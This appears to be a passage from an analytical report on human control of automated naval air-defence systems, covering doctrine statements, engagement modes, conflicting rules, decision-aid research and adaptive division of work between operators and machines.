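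SSDS gave the crew a larger role. According to Whitely, the ship's operators enter the parameters for semi-automatic and automatic engagement, then watch the doctrine and its changing status while the system works. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the specification for the Navy's combat system manuals, refers to a "doctrine management function" through which people manually enter doctrine to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. The specification requires a ship's manual to explain how this affects the response to an ordinary threat.

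Whitely illustrates this with a scenario adapted from a planning document. Three amphibious ships are off a tense coast, under rules of engagement that leave very little room to act early. Their commander has had each ship practise its quick-reaction doctrine regularly. Earlier in the evening, the ships' tactical action officers, who direct the weapons, entered the local doctrine. They based it on the commander's instructions and on what they knew about the threat and how the ships' defences might interfere with one another.

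An aircraft then leaves the stream of commercial traffic. Its identity changes from assumed friendly to assumed hostile, then to hostile when it releases missiles. SSDS alerts the officers, who assess the targets, engage them first in semi-automatic mode, and switch to full automatic mode for the last ones. One ship is outside the data link that connects the others, but its SSDS automatically shoots down a missile that got through.

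The scenario is invented, and it comes from the laboratory that helped to design the system, so everything works and nobody mistakes an airliner for the attacker. Still, it shows the intended division of labour, in which people make most of their decisions hours before the attack and the system carries them out in minutes.

Writing rules in advance moves human judgement earlier, when there is time to think but less information. At six in the evening, the tactical action officer can discuss a speed limit with the commander and look up the airline schedule, but can't know that a friendly jet will come back at midnight with broken equipment. An operator who approves each shot can see the actual track but may have only a few seconds to look at it.

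ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon has been fielded. Doctrine statements are a partial exception because a crew can tighten a rule on the day it is needed, but only by using criteria that the designers supplied. If the software has no criterion for "inside a civilian airway", for example, the crew cannot add one at sea.

Checking the rules is difficult too. Hyer, Johnston and Roe (1995) report that computer models are a main source of data on how combat systems perform, especially against the hardest threats, because the Navy can rarely recreate such attacks at sea. They expected tight budgets to make modelling even more important in developing, testing and approving tactical doctrine. A model can run the same rule against thousands of simulated tracks. But if the rule's writers and the model's builders share a mistaken belief about how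 friendly aircraft behave, these tests won't reveal it.

The Navy tested SSDS with live weapons on USS Whidbey Island in June 1993. A demonstration version combined seven sensors and three weapon systems, and it engaged two targets almost simultaneously, from detection to firing, without human help. Norcutt reports that the targets were a towed decoy and a remotely piloted jet. The test was good evidence that the whole chain could run automatically, but much weaker evidence about the rules, because hitting two intended targets doesn't show that the system would leave everything else alone.

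### How a person stops an engagement

In the system Roe describes, an operator could override the computer in any mode and at any time. A "hold-fire" order stopped the weapon from firing, and "break-engage" ended the engagement of a target, though the operator could restart it later. The firing officer for each weapon kept control of the engagement, so a second person could intervene.

If a target's identity changed to friend, the computer automatically cancelled the order to engage. The crew could therefore stop a shot by correcting the target's identity as well as by using the weapon controls.

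But if the sensors lost a track that the ship was already engaging, the computer continued with an estimated position until the engagement could be ended. That makes sense for a missile that briefly disappears behind the waves.

Before SSDS Mk 2 fires, it has the ship's identification equipment challenge the target again. A friendly aircraft sometimes fails to reply only because its signal has faded, which depends on its height, its speed and the state of the air. According to Thomas and colleagues, the system is meant to make at least three challenges when there is time, spaced so that they can't all fall within the same fade. Repeated challenges would not have helped the Tornado over Kuwait, whose identification equipment had most likely lost power.

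All these safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem. Prengaman and colleagues, who strongly favour automatic engagement, accept that it risks a wrong decision with little or no time to intervene. They add that if the system fires at things that aren't there, commanders will quickly lose confidence in it and may stop using the automatic modes.

### Command by veto

Supervised automatic mode resembles one way navies already command people. A senior commander at sea can't personally direct every aircraft, submarine hunt and missile defence, so each job goes to a subordinate. Subordinates keep the commander informed and act on their own initiative within the commander's instructions, without waiting for approval. The commander intervenes mainly to forbid something. This is command by veto, which the US Navy calls command by negation.

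A doctrine statement may seem natural to a navy used to working this way. The captain or tactical action officer sets limits, the system acts within them, and a person intervenes only to veto an action. Human-factors specialists would call this a form of supervisory control, in which the operator instructs and monitors an automatic process instead of carrying out each step.

Unlike a doctrine statement, a good subordinate will hesitate, ask a question or look again when a case arises that the instructions didn't foresee. The system checks only whether a track matches the statement, so it gives the friendly jet in the table above no more scrutiny than the missile. However, a commander can read a doctrine statement before the battle and work out how it will treat a given track, which isn't possible with a subordinate's judgment.

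A veto also does little good if it can't arrive in time. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no proper link to its battalion, so nobody above it had much chance to object, and the crew relied on existing instructions and settings that proved fatal. In Whitely's scenario, the amphibious ship outside the data link also had to rely on the instructions and settings it already had, but these were sound, and its independence saved it.

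### One mode for the set, or one for each rule

A ship needs more than one rule. Suppose the crew splits the earlier rule in two, so that hostile and unknown tracks have separate rules, and adds a third rule for decoys. It can give the whole rule set one mode or give each rule its own:

| Rule | Whole set in supervised automatic | Whole set in semi-automatic | A mode for each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
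| Fast hostile track heading for the ship: fire missiles | Fires unless stopped | Waits for consent | Supervised automatic |
| Fast unknown track heading for the ship: fire missiles | Fires unless stopped | Waits for consent | Semi-automatic |
| Track emits a missile's radar signal: launch decoys | Launches unless stopped | Waits for consent | Automatic |

If the whole set of rules shares one mode, neither available mode suits every rule. Supervised automatic mode puts the friendly jet in danger again. Semi-automatic mode is safer for the jet, but even the decoys, which are unlikely to kill anybody, can't be launched until someone presses a button. If each rule has its own mode, the system only issues a recommendation about the jet and still responds immediately to the hostile missile.

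A single mode for the whole set helps under pressure because the crew can put every rule into force with one action. The crew can also rehearse the set as a whole, as the commander in Whitely's scenario had the ships do. If the crew can switch each of ten rules on or off separately, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the crew will have practised very few of them.

The person who activates a rule set has to know what is in it. But another officer may have entered the rules on an earlier watch, and one rule may cover a kind of track that nobody is thinking about. If a single switch activates a long rule set, using it could cause an engagement that nobody intended, as the order to ready Patriot's launchers did in 2003.

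Public accounts suggest that the Navy's systems allow more than one mode at a time. In Roe's system, the doctrine determined whether each engagement order was automatic or semi-automatic, and it could differ between sectors that the operator drew around the ship. Whitely also describes both semi-automatic and automatic engagement doctrine in SSDS. But Roe describes the whole program, too, as running in automatic, semi-automatic or manual mode. Perhaps this overall mode sets an upper limit, so that an automatic rule waits for consent whenever the program is in semi-automatic mode. That would be sensible, but it is an inference, and whether it is correct matters to an operator who expects one control to change how every rule operates.

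### When two rules match the same track

Rules eventually overlap. Suppose aircraft return to a nearby carrier through a sector north-east of the ship. To protect them, the crew adds a rule against automatically engaging anything in the sector. Then a track labelled hostile comes down the sector at 560 knots, heading for the ship. It matches both the new rule and the rule that calls for automatic fire on fast hostile tracks.

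A designer can resolve a conflict between rules in several ways. The system could apply the more restrictive rule and wait for a person, or apply the more permissive one and fire. It could also follow a ranking the crew set in advance, or whichever rule was activated last, though then the outcome would depend on the order in which someone activated the rules, perhaps an hour earlier.

None of these rules gets every case right. A real missile in the sector and a friendly jet wrongly labelled hostile can look identical to the computer. A rule that holds fire on such tracks risks letting the missile hit the ship, and one that permits fire risks shooting down the jet. Choosing which rule prevails therefore means deciding which mistake is worse, which is a decision more for a commander than a programmer.

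Thomas and colleagues write that SSDS Mk 2 makes its engagement decisions through doctrine, but don't give an order of precedence among doctrine statements. Other evidence suggests that restraint takes precedence, at least in some cases. In the 1991 system, a change of identity to friend cancelled an engagement that the rules had already ordered, and an operator's override took precedence over any mode. Patriot's weapons-hold zones also overrode its automatic mode. None of this shows what SSDS or Aegis does when two valid doctrine statements conflict over the same hostile track.

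Dividing the sky into sectors reduces the problem because each sector can have its own doctrine, but tracks move between sectors. A missile at 560 knots covers a nautical mile in about six and a half seconds, so it can cross from a sector where the ship waits into one where the ship fires while the operator is still reading the recommendation.

More rules mean more possible overlaps. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs will never match the same track, but someone has to check them all. Hamill (1986) noticed a related problem in doctrine for coordinating forces under separate commanders. As doctrine covers more conditions and actions, each commander's choice depends more on their own view of the situation and is harder for the others to predict. Simple doctrine that suits every unit is more uniform but somewhat less effective in each place.

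Hamill was writing about people, whereas a computer will apply twenty overlapping rules the same way every time, given the same data. The crew still has to predict the result, though, and two ships with slightly different track data can get different results from identical rules.

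## How can different functions be automated to different degrees?

A missile that flies just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is close to the ship. Prengaman and colleagues estimated that a ship can first detect one at about 10 nautical miles. A supersonic missile covers half a nautical mile every second, so the ship has about 20 seconds before impact. A manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, so the engineers concluded that a ship couldn't rely on one against such a missile.

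When the 15 seconds are up, the missile is 2.5 nautical miles away and the ship hasn't fired yet. The delay also costs the ship its chance to shoot again after a miss. If one shot stops a missile with probability *p*, then *M* independent shots stop it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ

If one shot has an 80% chance of stopping a missile (*p* = 0.8), three shots have a 99.2% chance. Against two missiles at once, the chance of stopping both is 64% with one shot at each and about 98% with three at each. Prengaman and colleagues think a ship typically needs to be able to engage each missile three times.

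The result depends heavily on the missile's speed. The 560-knot missile in the previous section's example would take 64 seconds to cover the same 10 nautical miles, leaving 49 seconds after a 15-second decision. Even when time is short, a crew could let the machine find, track and sort targets, and keep whichever steps it still has time for. Which steps to hand over depends partly on what happens when the machine gets each one wrong.

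### A limit on mistakes for each action

Before SSDS fires at a track, it may alert the operators, point a tracking radar at the track and launch decoys. It could do any of these in response to a track that doesn't correspond to a real object. Pointing a radar at empty air wastes a little radar time, while firing a missile wastes the missile and endangers anyone nearby. The Johns Hopkins laboratory therefore set a separate limit on how often each action may happen by mistake. Prengaman and colleagues report that the Navy's ship-defence specialists generally accept these limits.

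Most of the limits are multiples of *x*, a classified number of hours. The table uses an invented value of 100 hours for *x* and adds the track-quality score (explained in the previous section) that each action would then need.

| Action | Limit on mistakes | If *x* were 100 hours | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the operators | Once in 24 hours | Once a day | 1.38 |
| Recommend firing, or launch decoys automatically | Once in *x* hours | About once in 4 days | 2 |
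| Fire the close-in gun automatically | Once in 10*x* hours | About once in 6 weeks | 3 |
| Fire missiles automatically | Once in 100*x* hours | About once in 14 months | 4 |

The 24-hour limit also appears to apply to pointing a tracking radar. Automatic gunfire needs one point more than a recommendation, and automatic missile fire needs two points more, whatever the value of *x*. A doubtful track can therefore trigger an alert well before it qualifies for automatic fire. A single threshold would make alerts come too late or missiles launch too easily.

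Low-risk actions also make high-risk ones more reliable. A search radar that turns once every few seconds gathers evidence slowly, while a supersonic missile covers a nautical mile in two seconds. When an important track's score is too low for engagement, SSDS points a tracking radar at it. That radar measures the target much more often, so the score of a real target climbs very quickly. SSDS can do this on its own because a mistake does little harm.

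The crew can accept more mistakes in exchange for speed. The quick-reaction setting for missiles requires only the score needed for a recommendation and allows up to 100 times as many false launches as the normal limit.

The crew can also give each weapon its own mode. Prengaman and colleagues give an example of a doctrine statement for unknown air tracks, in which missiles and the gun are automatic against anything faster than 500 knots, while decoys are semi-automatic. The missiles, unlike the gun, also require one invalid reply to the encrypted identification challenge. It seems odd to require consent to launch a decoy but not a missile, and the engineers don't explain the choice. The example shows that engagement, which is a single row in the earlier allocation tables, can have several modes at once.

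The quality score doesn't distinguish friendly jets from missiles, so these limits do little to protect friendly aircraft. Prengaman and colleagues treat an attack on friendly forces as a separate and very serious kind of error, and look to automatic identification to prevent it.

### Giving people information or giving them advice

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information, but automating decisions only moderately unless the machine is perfectly reliable. They would leave the final decision to a person when lives are at stake.

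They aren't quite consistent about how reliable the machine must be, asking for 100% in one place and "very high" reliability in another. No real system reaches 100%, so under the strict version nobody should ever heavily automate the decision to fire. Under the looser version, a designer could argue that a system that fires at a false track once in 14 months is reliable enough.

Their main evidence comes from an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield, picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to fight it. The computer gave one of four kinds of help:

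- Information only: a list of possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the units
- Low decision automation: all the pairings, in order of priority
- Medium decision automation: the best three pairings
- High decision automation: the single best pairing

The decision aids were right 80% of the time at the higher level of reliability and 60% at the lower. Correct advice made people's choices more accurate, and the gain grew as the advice became more specific. People also decided faster with a reliable decision aid. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids, but not with the information aid.

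The fall was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo see this as a paradox of decision aids, because the more often an aid is right, the less people check it. They think the information aid did less harm because people still had to look at the facts and weigh the options themselves. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had found a similar pattern in an air-defence task, where wrong advice did more harm when the computer recommended an identity for a target than when it only gave information about the target.

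Even a ranked list of every option counted as a decision aid, and it did harm when it was wrong. Patriot's semi-automatic mode also gives the operator a ranked list of targets, so requiring the operator's consent doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

But the experiment doesn't show that decision aids reduce average accuracy. At 80% reliability, an aid gives four right recommendations for every wrong one, so average accuracy would fall only if each wrong recommendation lowered it more than four times as much as each right one raised it. The argument for moderation is strongest where one kind of mistake is much worse than the others. For example, a crew might reasonably give up some average accuracy to avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft.

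The map in the experiment also showed which units were friendly and which were enemy, so participants did not have to identify units themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence about bad advice on whom to fight, but weak evidence that heavily automating identification is safe.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tests a suggestion from earlier research that more automation helps with routine work but leaves people less able to take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

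In the new experiment, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to stop aircraft from coming too close to one another. For half of them, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student judged whether they would conflict. For the other half, the computer found the conflicts and resolved them itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

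The students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the computer had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The students with the highlighting also stepped in more often when the aircraft were not going to conflict.

A delay of 12 seconds would take more than half the time a ship has against a supersonic missile, although students directing airliners are a poor guide to how fast a trained crew would react. A needless change of height does little harm, but the equivalent in air defence might be an attack on a harmless aircraft. Giving people information and leaving the decision to them can therefore cause mistakes of its own. Both versions failed only by missing conflicts, whereas in Patriot's fratricides the system responded to a threat that wasn't there.

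### Breaking functions into tasks

Designers have to separate information from decisions before they can automate them to different degrees. *Adaptive Automation Design and Implementation* (Bindewald, 2015), a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a method for separating them that Bindewald developed with colleagues.

Bindewald distinguishes functions from tasks. A function is something the system has to do, regardless of who does it. It becomes a task when the designer gives it to a person or a machine. In his terms, identification is a function, and identification by an operator is a task. The method has seven steps:

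1. State the goal of the system.
2. List the main functions needed to reach it.
3. Break these down until it would be impractical to split any of them between a person and a machine.
4. Draw a diagram showing which functions need information from which others.
5. Give each function to a person or the machine.
6. Add the communication tasks that this division creates.
7. Choose which tasks may switch between person and machine while the system is running.

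The sixth step shows that handoffs between the machine and a person create work that is easy to overlook. When the machine hands work to a person, it has to display what it has found, and the person has to notice and understand it. Handing work back to the machine creates two similar tasks.

In a simplified case, the six naval tasks happen once each and in order. If the machine does the first five and a person does the last, there is one handoff and two extra tasks. If they alternate, there are five handoffs and ten extra tasks. At one second each, those ten tasks would take half the time available against a supersonic missile. A fine division of control can therefore be too slow even if each function goes to whichever does it better.

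Kennedy (2005), in *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*, made a similar complaint about plans for US Army vehicles. The Army hoped that advanced automation would take over many of the soldiers' tasks, but he argued that the usual design approach instead changed the soldiers' work, often in unintended ways. He proposed dividing the work into five stages, each with its own level of automation, and applied the idea to a vehicle's local defence and to the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship.

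Letting tasks switch between person and machine adds further complexity. Six tasks that switch independently allow 64 arrangements, but if the designer puts them into two groups that each switch as a unit, there are only four. Bindewald looks for groups of functions that share a lot of information, because keeping them together avoids handoffs.

He demonstrates this on Space Navigator, a computer game in which the player draws routes that take spaceships to their planets while avoiding collisions and no-fly zones. He groups the functions for choosing which ship needs attention, so that the machine can take them over when the screen gets crowded. The player keeps drawing the routes, because drawing is linked to too many other functions and is hard to automate well.

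The game makes the method easy to follow, but it is poor evidence that the method would improve a combat system. The method also treats handoffs mainly as a drawback. In a combat system, a handoff may be the only time a person looks at the machine's work and can notice a mistake, so the design with the fewest handoffs isn't necessarily the safest.

### Mixed levels for uncrewed boats

The 2026 study of uncrewed boats by van Tuijn and colleagues applied different levels of automation to different steps of a naval surveillance mission. The researchers divided the work using the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making whose steps are observe, orient, decide and act. Their mixed design worked like this:

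| Step | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and prioritises information | Call up the detailed data |
| Orient | Labels what it has found and gives reasons | Check an unfiltered view and correct the interpretation |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and gives reasons | Choose an action, or create a new one |
| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres | Override them afterwards where possible, and approve safety-critical actions beforehand |

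This is close to what Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend, with more automation in the first two steps than in the decision. But the ranked actions resemble the list that misled people in Rovira's experiment when it was wrong. The reasons and the unfiltered view might help an operator catch such mistakes, if the operator has time to look at them.

The evidence for the mixed design is very thin. None of the four experts tried both the mixed design and the two uniform ones, so none could compare them directly. The study reports the experts' preferences but not how quickly or accurately they worked.

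Van Tuijn and colleagues write in their abstract that the experts "confirmed" that mixed designs best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the claims about the mixed design still need a full evaluation. The conclusion better fits the evidence, which is the opinions of four people. Van Tuijn and colleagues also warn that heavy automation of the first two steps could make operators rely on the machine too much and step in too late.

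### When one function depends on another

Functions can be automated to different degrees and still depend on one another's results. An operator may have complete control over whether to fire but have only the machine's identification to rely on. In that case, the operator's consent adds little protection against mistaken identity.

Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a ship over several months. Identification is automatic, and the machine wrongly labels 1% of the aircraft, or ten, as attackers. Engagement is semi-automatic, so an operator has to consent to every shot.

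The designer might reason that the operator is also wrong only 1% of the time. Both would then be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases, and the ship would probably go years without attacking a friend. But this assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's. The correct calculation is

P(wrong shot) = P(machine mislabels the aircraft) × P(operator consents, given the wrong label)

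If the operator sees only a hostile symbol on the screen, the ten friendly aircraft look like real attackers. An operator who would consent to firing at a real attacker will also consent to firing at the friendly aircraft, so the second probability is close to 1. The ship attacks about ten friendly aircraft, 100 times as many as the designer expected.

Now suppose that the operator can also check flight plans, call the aircraft by radio or look at a camera image, and that these checks reveal eight of the ten errors:

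| Identification | Engagement | What the operator can see | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Makes no difference | 10 |
| Automatic | Semi-automatic | The machine's label | About 10 |
| Automatic | Semi-automatic | The label and separate evidence | 2 |

The last two rows have the same modes, yet one leads to five times as many attacks on friendly aircraft. The modes alone therefore do not show how much control a person has. That also depends on what information the person receives and whether it could reveal the machine's mistake.

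*Humanwashing* (2026), which criticizes the language of humans and "loops", similarly distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. Automated monitoring only gives people information, but somebody or something has already selected that information. An operator can therefore have full control over an action and still depend on the machine for the information used to decide whether to take it.

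In THAAD, a missile-defence system, the machine largely prepares the decision to launch and a person executes it. The person can stop the launch, but whether they would know when to stop it depends on what they can see besides the machine's conclusion.

The separate evidence has to be available when the operator needs it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no proper link to the battalion, which might have corrected the labelling of the aircraft as a missile.

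Consent has some value even when the operator sees only the system's label for a target, because the operator may know that friendly jets are due back or that the rules of engagement have just changed. Separate evidence also has a drawback, because an operator who checks every label may hesitate over a real missile.

One way to keep a person's judgement independent is to have them judge first. In a survey described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belongs to their own side or the enemy. They see a recommendation only after deciding, and can then compare it with their own answer.

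A crew could do something similar with distant aircraft. An aircraft detected 60 nautical miles away and flying at 480 knots takes seven and a half minutes to reach the ship, which may be long enough for an operator to identify it manually from the original evidence. Engagement could then be in supervised automatic mode, with the machine firing only at tracks that a person has labelled hostile. This reverses the usual advice by giving the early work to the person and the late work to the machine. It could still give the operator more influence over who gets shot at than a consent button would, provided they know that the label may set off an attack.

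A supersonic missile that appears 10 nautical miles away leaves the crew no time to identify it or decide whether to fire. The crew has to make its decisions beforehand, when it writes the doctrine statements.

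## How can automation be set for a class of tracks or a single track, and who changes the setting?

Most of the tracks around a warship are usually airliners, ferries and fishing boats. Someone has to look at each one, but only a few need much thought. A crew can't take advantage of that difference if it hands all identification to the machine or does it all itself.

In the 2000s, researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO designed a way to divide work by track as well as by task. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, call this object-oriented because it starts from the objects on the screen and treats tasks as actions on each object. A crew can then decide who identifies track 17, who watches it and who may engage it, and decide differently for track 18.

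### Two views of every track

In the Dutch design, the machine keeps working out what each track is and stores its conclusions separately from the operator's, whether or not an operator is looking at the same track. Arciszewski and colleagues compare the machine to a "virtual team member" with its own picture of the situation.

The software compares the operator's view of each track with the machine's. Suppose an operator labels an aircraft neutral because it is following an airway, but it later descends and turns towards the ship. The machine changes its label to suspect while the operator's is still neutral, so the system alerts the operator. If the operator had already changed the label to suspect, there would be no alert. De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, explain that the system should interrupt people only with evidence that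 changes the picture they already have.

Keeping both the operator's and the machine's views of a track makes it easy to pass the track to the machine, since the system just starts using the view the machine already has. Passing a track back is harder, because an operator who hasn't looked at it for twenty minutes has only an old view, or none.

The comparison works as a check only while the operator and the machine judge tracks independently. If an operator accepts the machine's labels without looking, the two will agree even when the labels are wrong. If the machine has been handling a track alone, there is no fresh human view to compare with its own. The check therefore weakens as the machine takes over more of the work, which is when the crew would most want it.

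### Four levels, one with a misleading name

Because the machine always has a view, the level of automation depends on what the system does with that view. De Greef and Arciszewski define four levels:

| Level | What the machine does | If the operator does nothing | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its view when the operator asks | The operator's view stands | Manual |
| CONSENT | Also alerts the operator when the two views differ | The operator's view stands | Manual, with alerts |
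| VETO | Acts on its own view and alerts the operator | The machine's view takes effect | Supervised automatic |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | The machine's view takes effect | Automatic |

Under the CONSENT setting, the machine points out disagreements. The name can mislead because most writing about weapons uses "consent" to mean an operator's permission to fire. An operator who sets engagement to CONSENT has not permitted anything, and the definition does not have the machine prepare a shot and wait for approval, as it would in semi-automatic mode. CONSENT is closer to approval in identification, where an operator can respond to an alert by accepting the machine's label.

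As with the four modes, the large change comes in the middle, because above that point the rest of the ship may act on a label that nobody has approved.

### Working agreements

If every task on every track has its own level of automation, someone has to set a great many levels. The Dutch solution is a working agreement, in which the user decides in advance the least and the most the machine may do. During the mission, the machine can change its level only within those limits. Arciszewski and colleagues intend the limits to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that the user never meant to give it.

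Here is an invented agreement for two tasks:

| Track | Identification | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | ADVICE to VETO | ADVICE only |
| Friendly | CONSENT to VETO | ADVICE only |
| Unknown or suspect | CONSENT only | CONSENT only |
| Missile heading for the ship | CONSENT to VETO | CONSENT to VETO |

The upper limits keep the machine from engaging an unknown aircraft, however busy the crew becomes. The lower limits are useful too, because if the one for suspect tracks were reduced to ADVICE, the machine could stop reporting disagreements about them during a quiet hour, and an operator might assume there were none.

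When the two limits are the same, the machine has no choice to make, as with the tasks that van Tuijn and colleagues would lock to human approval for a whole mission. An agreement can therefore describe either a fixed or a changing division of work.

A working agreement doesn't reduce the number of settings. Four levels allow ten pairs of limits (four in which both limits are the same level and six in which they differ), and the crew has to choose a pair for each task and class of track. But the crew can do this in harbour, where there is time to debate the choices. An agreement is also less specific than a doctrine statement, which specifies what happens when a track meets its conditions. The agreement sets only the limits, so something else still has to pick the level within them from minute to minute.

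The limits follow the track's label, so a mislabelled track gets the wrong ones.

### Twenty tracks

Suppose one operator is responsible for identifying and monitoring twenty tracks under this agreement. The workload model the Dutch researchers used includes a rule of thumb that people should not be busy more than 70 to 80% of the available time.

Tracks take different amounts of effort. In their 2007 paper, de Greef and Arciszewski sort them by the kind of thinking involved. Friendly and neutral tracks need only routine skill. A hostile track calls for known rules, while an unknown or suspect one has to be puzzled out. The seconds in this table are invented, but follow that order:

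| Identity | Tracks | Seconds per track each minute | Total seconds each minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Friendly | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unknown | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Suspect | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Hostile | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 20 | | 58 |

The operator is busy for 58 seconds of every minute, or 97% of the time. The machine therefore takes over the twelve neutral tracks at VETO, where it updates their labels and reports what it does, and the operator can object. The operator keeps eight tracks, which take 34 seconds per minute, or 57% of the time. This removes 60% of the tracks but only 41% of the work, because the tracks that are safest to give away are also the easiest.

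Three unknown aircraft then appear, adding 18 seconds and bringing the operator to 87%. Under the agreement, the machine may also take the three friendly tracks, which lowers the figure to 77%. If two more unknown aircraft arrive, the operator will be back at 97%, with no tracks left that the machine may take. Because limits on the machine's authority also limit how much it can help, the crew must then find another operator or leave some tracks waiting.

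Suppose one of the neutral airliners leaves its airway and the machine relabels it suspect. The agreement allows nothing above CONSENT for suspect tracks, so the airliner's track goes back to the operator. This happens at a bad moment, and the operator may not have looked at the track since it first appeared. But the work is divided this way so that the operator gets the tracks that need a person's attention.

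When the operator's load falls, the machine should return the neutral tracks too. Returning all twelve would add 40 percentage points to that load, so if the machine did this as soon as the load dropped below 80%, it would have to take them away again immediately. It should wait until the load is below about 40%, or return them a few at a time.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

Johnson (2025) calls "who can change the allocation and when" a central choice in designing such systems. In adaptable automation the person makes the change, and in adaptive automation the machine does. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, adaptive automation gives people less to do than adaptable automation but is harder for them to predict.

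Much of the research on adaptable automation is modelled on the way people delegate to one another. Miller (2002) discusses a US military programme that aimed to have one person control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft, possibly while flying an aircraft of their own. Miller points out that busy people have long directed the work of several others, which they manage by leaving most of the details out of their instructions.

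*Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes a "playbook" like a sports team's, where a coach calls a play by name and every player knows what to do. For this to work with machines, the supervisor and the automation need the same model of how each large task breaks down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then delegate at whatever level suits the moment. The paper describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft.

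Suppose a ship has a play called "watch the northern approach" that uses three uncrewed aircraft. On a busy night, the operator names the play and leaves the rest to the machine. With more time, the operator can choose which aircraft covers the coast, or even draw its route. The operator therefore decides each time how finely to divide control, instead of the designer fixing it in advance. One command can also fill many cells of the allocation table at once, as activating a rule set does.

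Plays, like other instructions written in advance, may not fit the situation. The operator then has to adapt a poorly fitting play or build the details by hand. This is most likely when something unexpected happens. *Designing by Degree* includes a version called "play delegation", in which the machine picks the play within limits set by the human, who then has some time to veto it. This saves the operator a decision but makes the scheme less adaptable.

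The more basic objection is that an overloaded operator may never delegate anything. De Greef and Arciszewski think such a person would very likely neglect the extra job of switching. To delegate, the operator has to notice the overload, choose which work to give away and operate the controls, all with no time to spare. The psychologist Earl Wiener called automation that makes such demands "clumsy". Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of air traffic control changing the runway during the last minutes of a descent, so that the pilots have to reprogram the computer that was supposed to save them work.

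People may not notice the overload either, so a machine that helps only when asked may help too late. De Greef and Arciszewski studied eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy in simulated missions. In the runs without adaptive help from the machine, participants answered alerts more slowly and left more tracks unidentified in the harder scenarios, yet they did not rate their workload any higher. They had apparently kept it comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One of them said he should have given the highest rating for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work.

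A colleague or supervisor could change the setting instead. But the supervisor would probably need an independent measure of the operator's workload, and a machine could use the same measure.

### What could tell the machine that help is needed?

The simplest trigger is a critical event. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when an enemy begins a surprise attack. Such a trigger is easy to explain, and a crew can match it to its tactics before a mission. But it works only for events that somebody has foreseen, and it doesn't account for the operator's state, so a crew gets the same help whether it is idle or overloaded.

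The setting can also depend on how well the operator is performing. Laboratories often measure this by adding an artificial second task and seeing how badly people do at it. De Greef and Arciszewski consider that unworkable on a real ship, so the measurement has to come from the real work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment in which people supervised uncrewed vehicles while watching a map. When a participant noticed fewer than half the changes on the map, automatic target recognition switched on.

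The Dutch researchers tried timing how long operators took to answer the system's alerts. One officer's average response time in three scenarios was 32.9 seconds, to which they added the standard error of 3 seconds. Any response slower than 35.9 seconds would count as a sign that the officer needed help. They applied this to one of the scenarios, which had 21 alerts in about 25 minutes. Seven responses were slower than the limit, two were within 3 seconds of the average, and the other twelve were faster.

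The standard error is an odd choice because it measures how uncertain the average is, not how much single responses vary, and it shrinks as data accumulate. With four times as many responses, it would fall to about 1.5 seconds and the threshold to 34.4 seconds. As the system collected more data on this officer, ordinary slow responses would exceed the threshold more often. A threshold based on the spread of the responses would avoid this.

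A better threshold would not fix the shortage of data. The system gives alerts only when the two views differ, so there were long gaps between alerts, one of more than seven minutes, during which there were no response times from which to assess the officer. The researchers later added a count of the disagreements between the two views, on the theory that an operator who is falling behind will have more and more outdated labels.

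A count of unanswered alerts also needs careful interpretation. In the naval simulations, warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did in the harder scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training, since officers concentrate on the difficult tracks and expect an assistant to handle the rest. A trigger that ignored rank would wrongly classify this as overload.

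Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity, don't depend on how often the system alerts the operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think these measures could react much faster than performance measures, which can take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes. De Greef and Arciszewski object that the body, too, responds only after the work has increased. Both can be right, since the body may respond after the work increases but before performance drops. A more serious difficulty is that an operator's heart may race while they are working hard and doing well, in which case they don't need work taken away. In 2007, nobody had reliably shown that the equipment would suit rugged use in the field.

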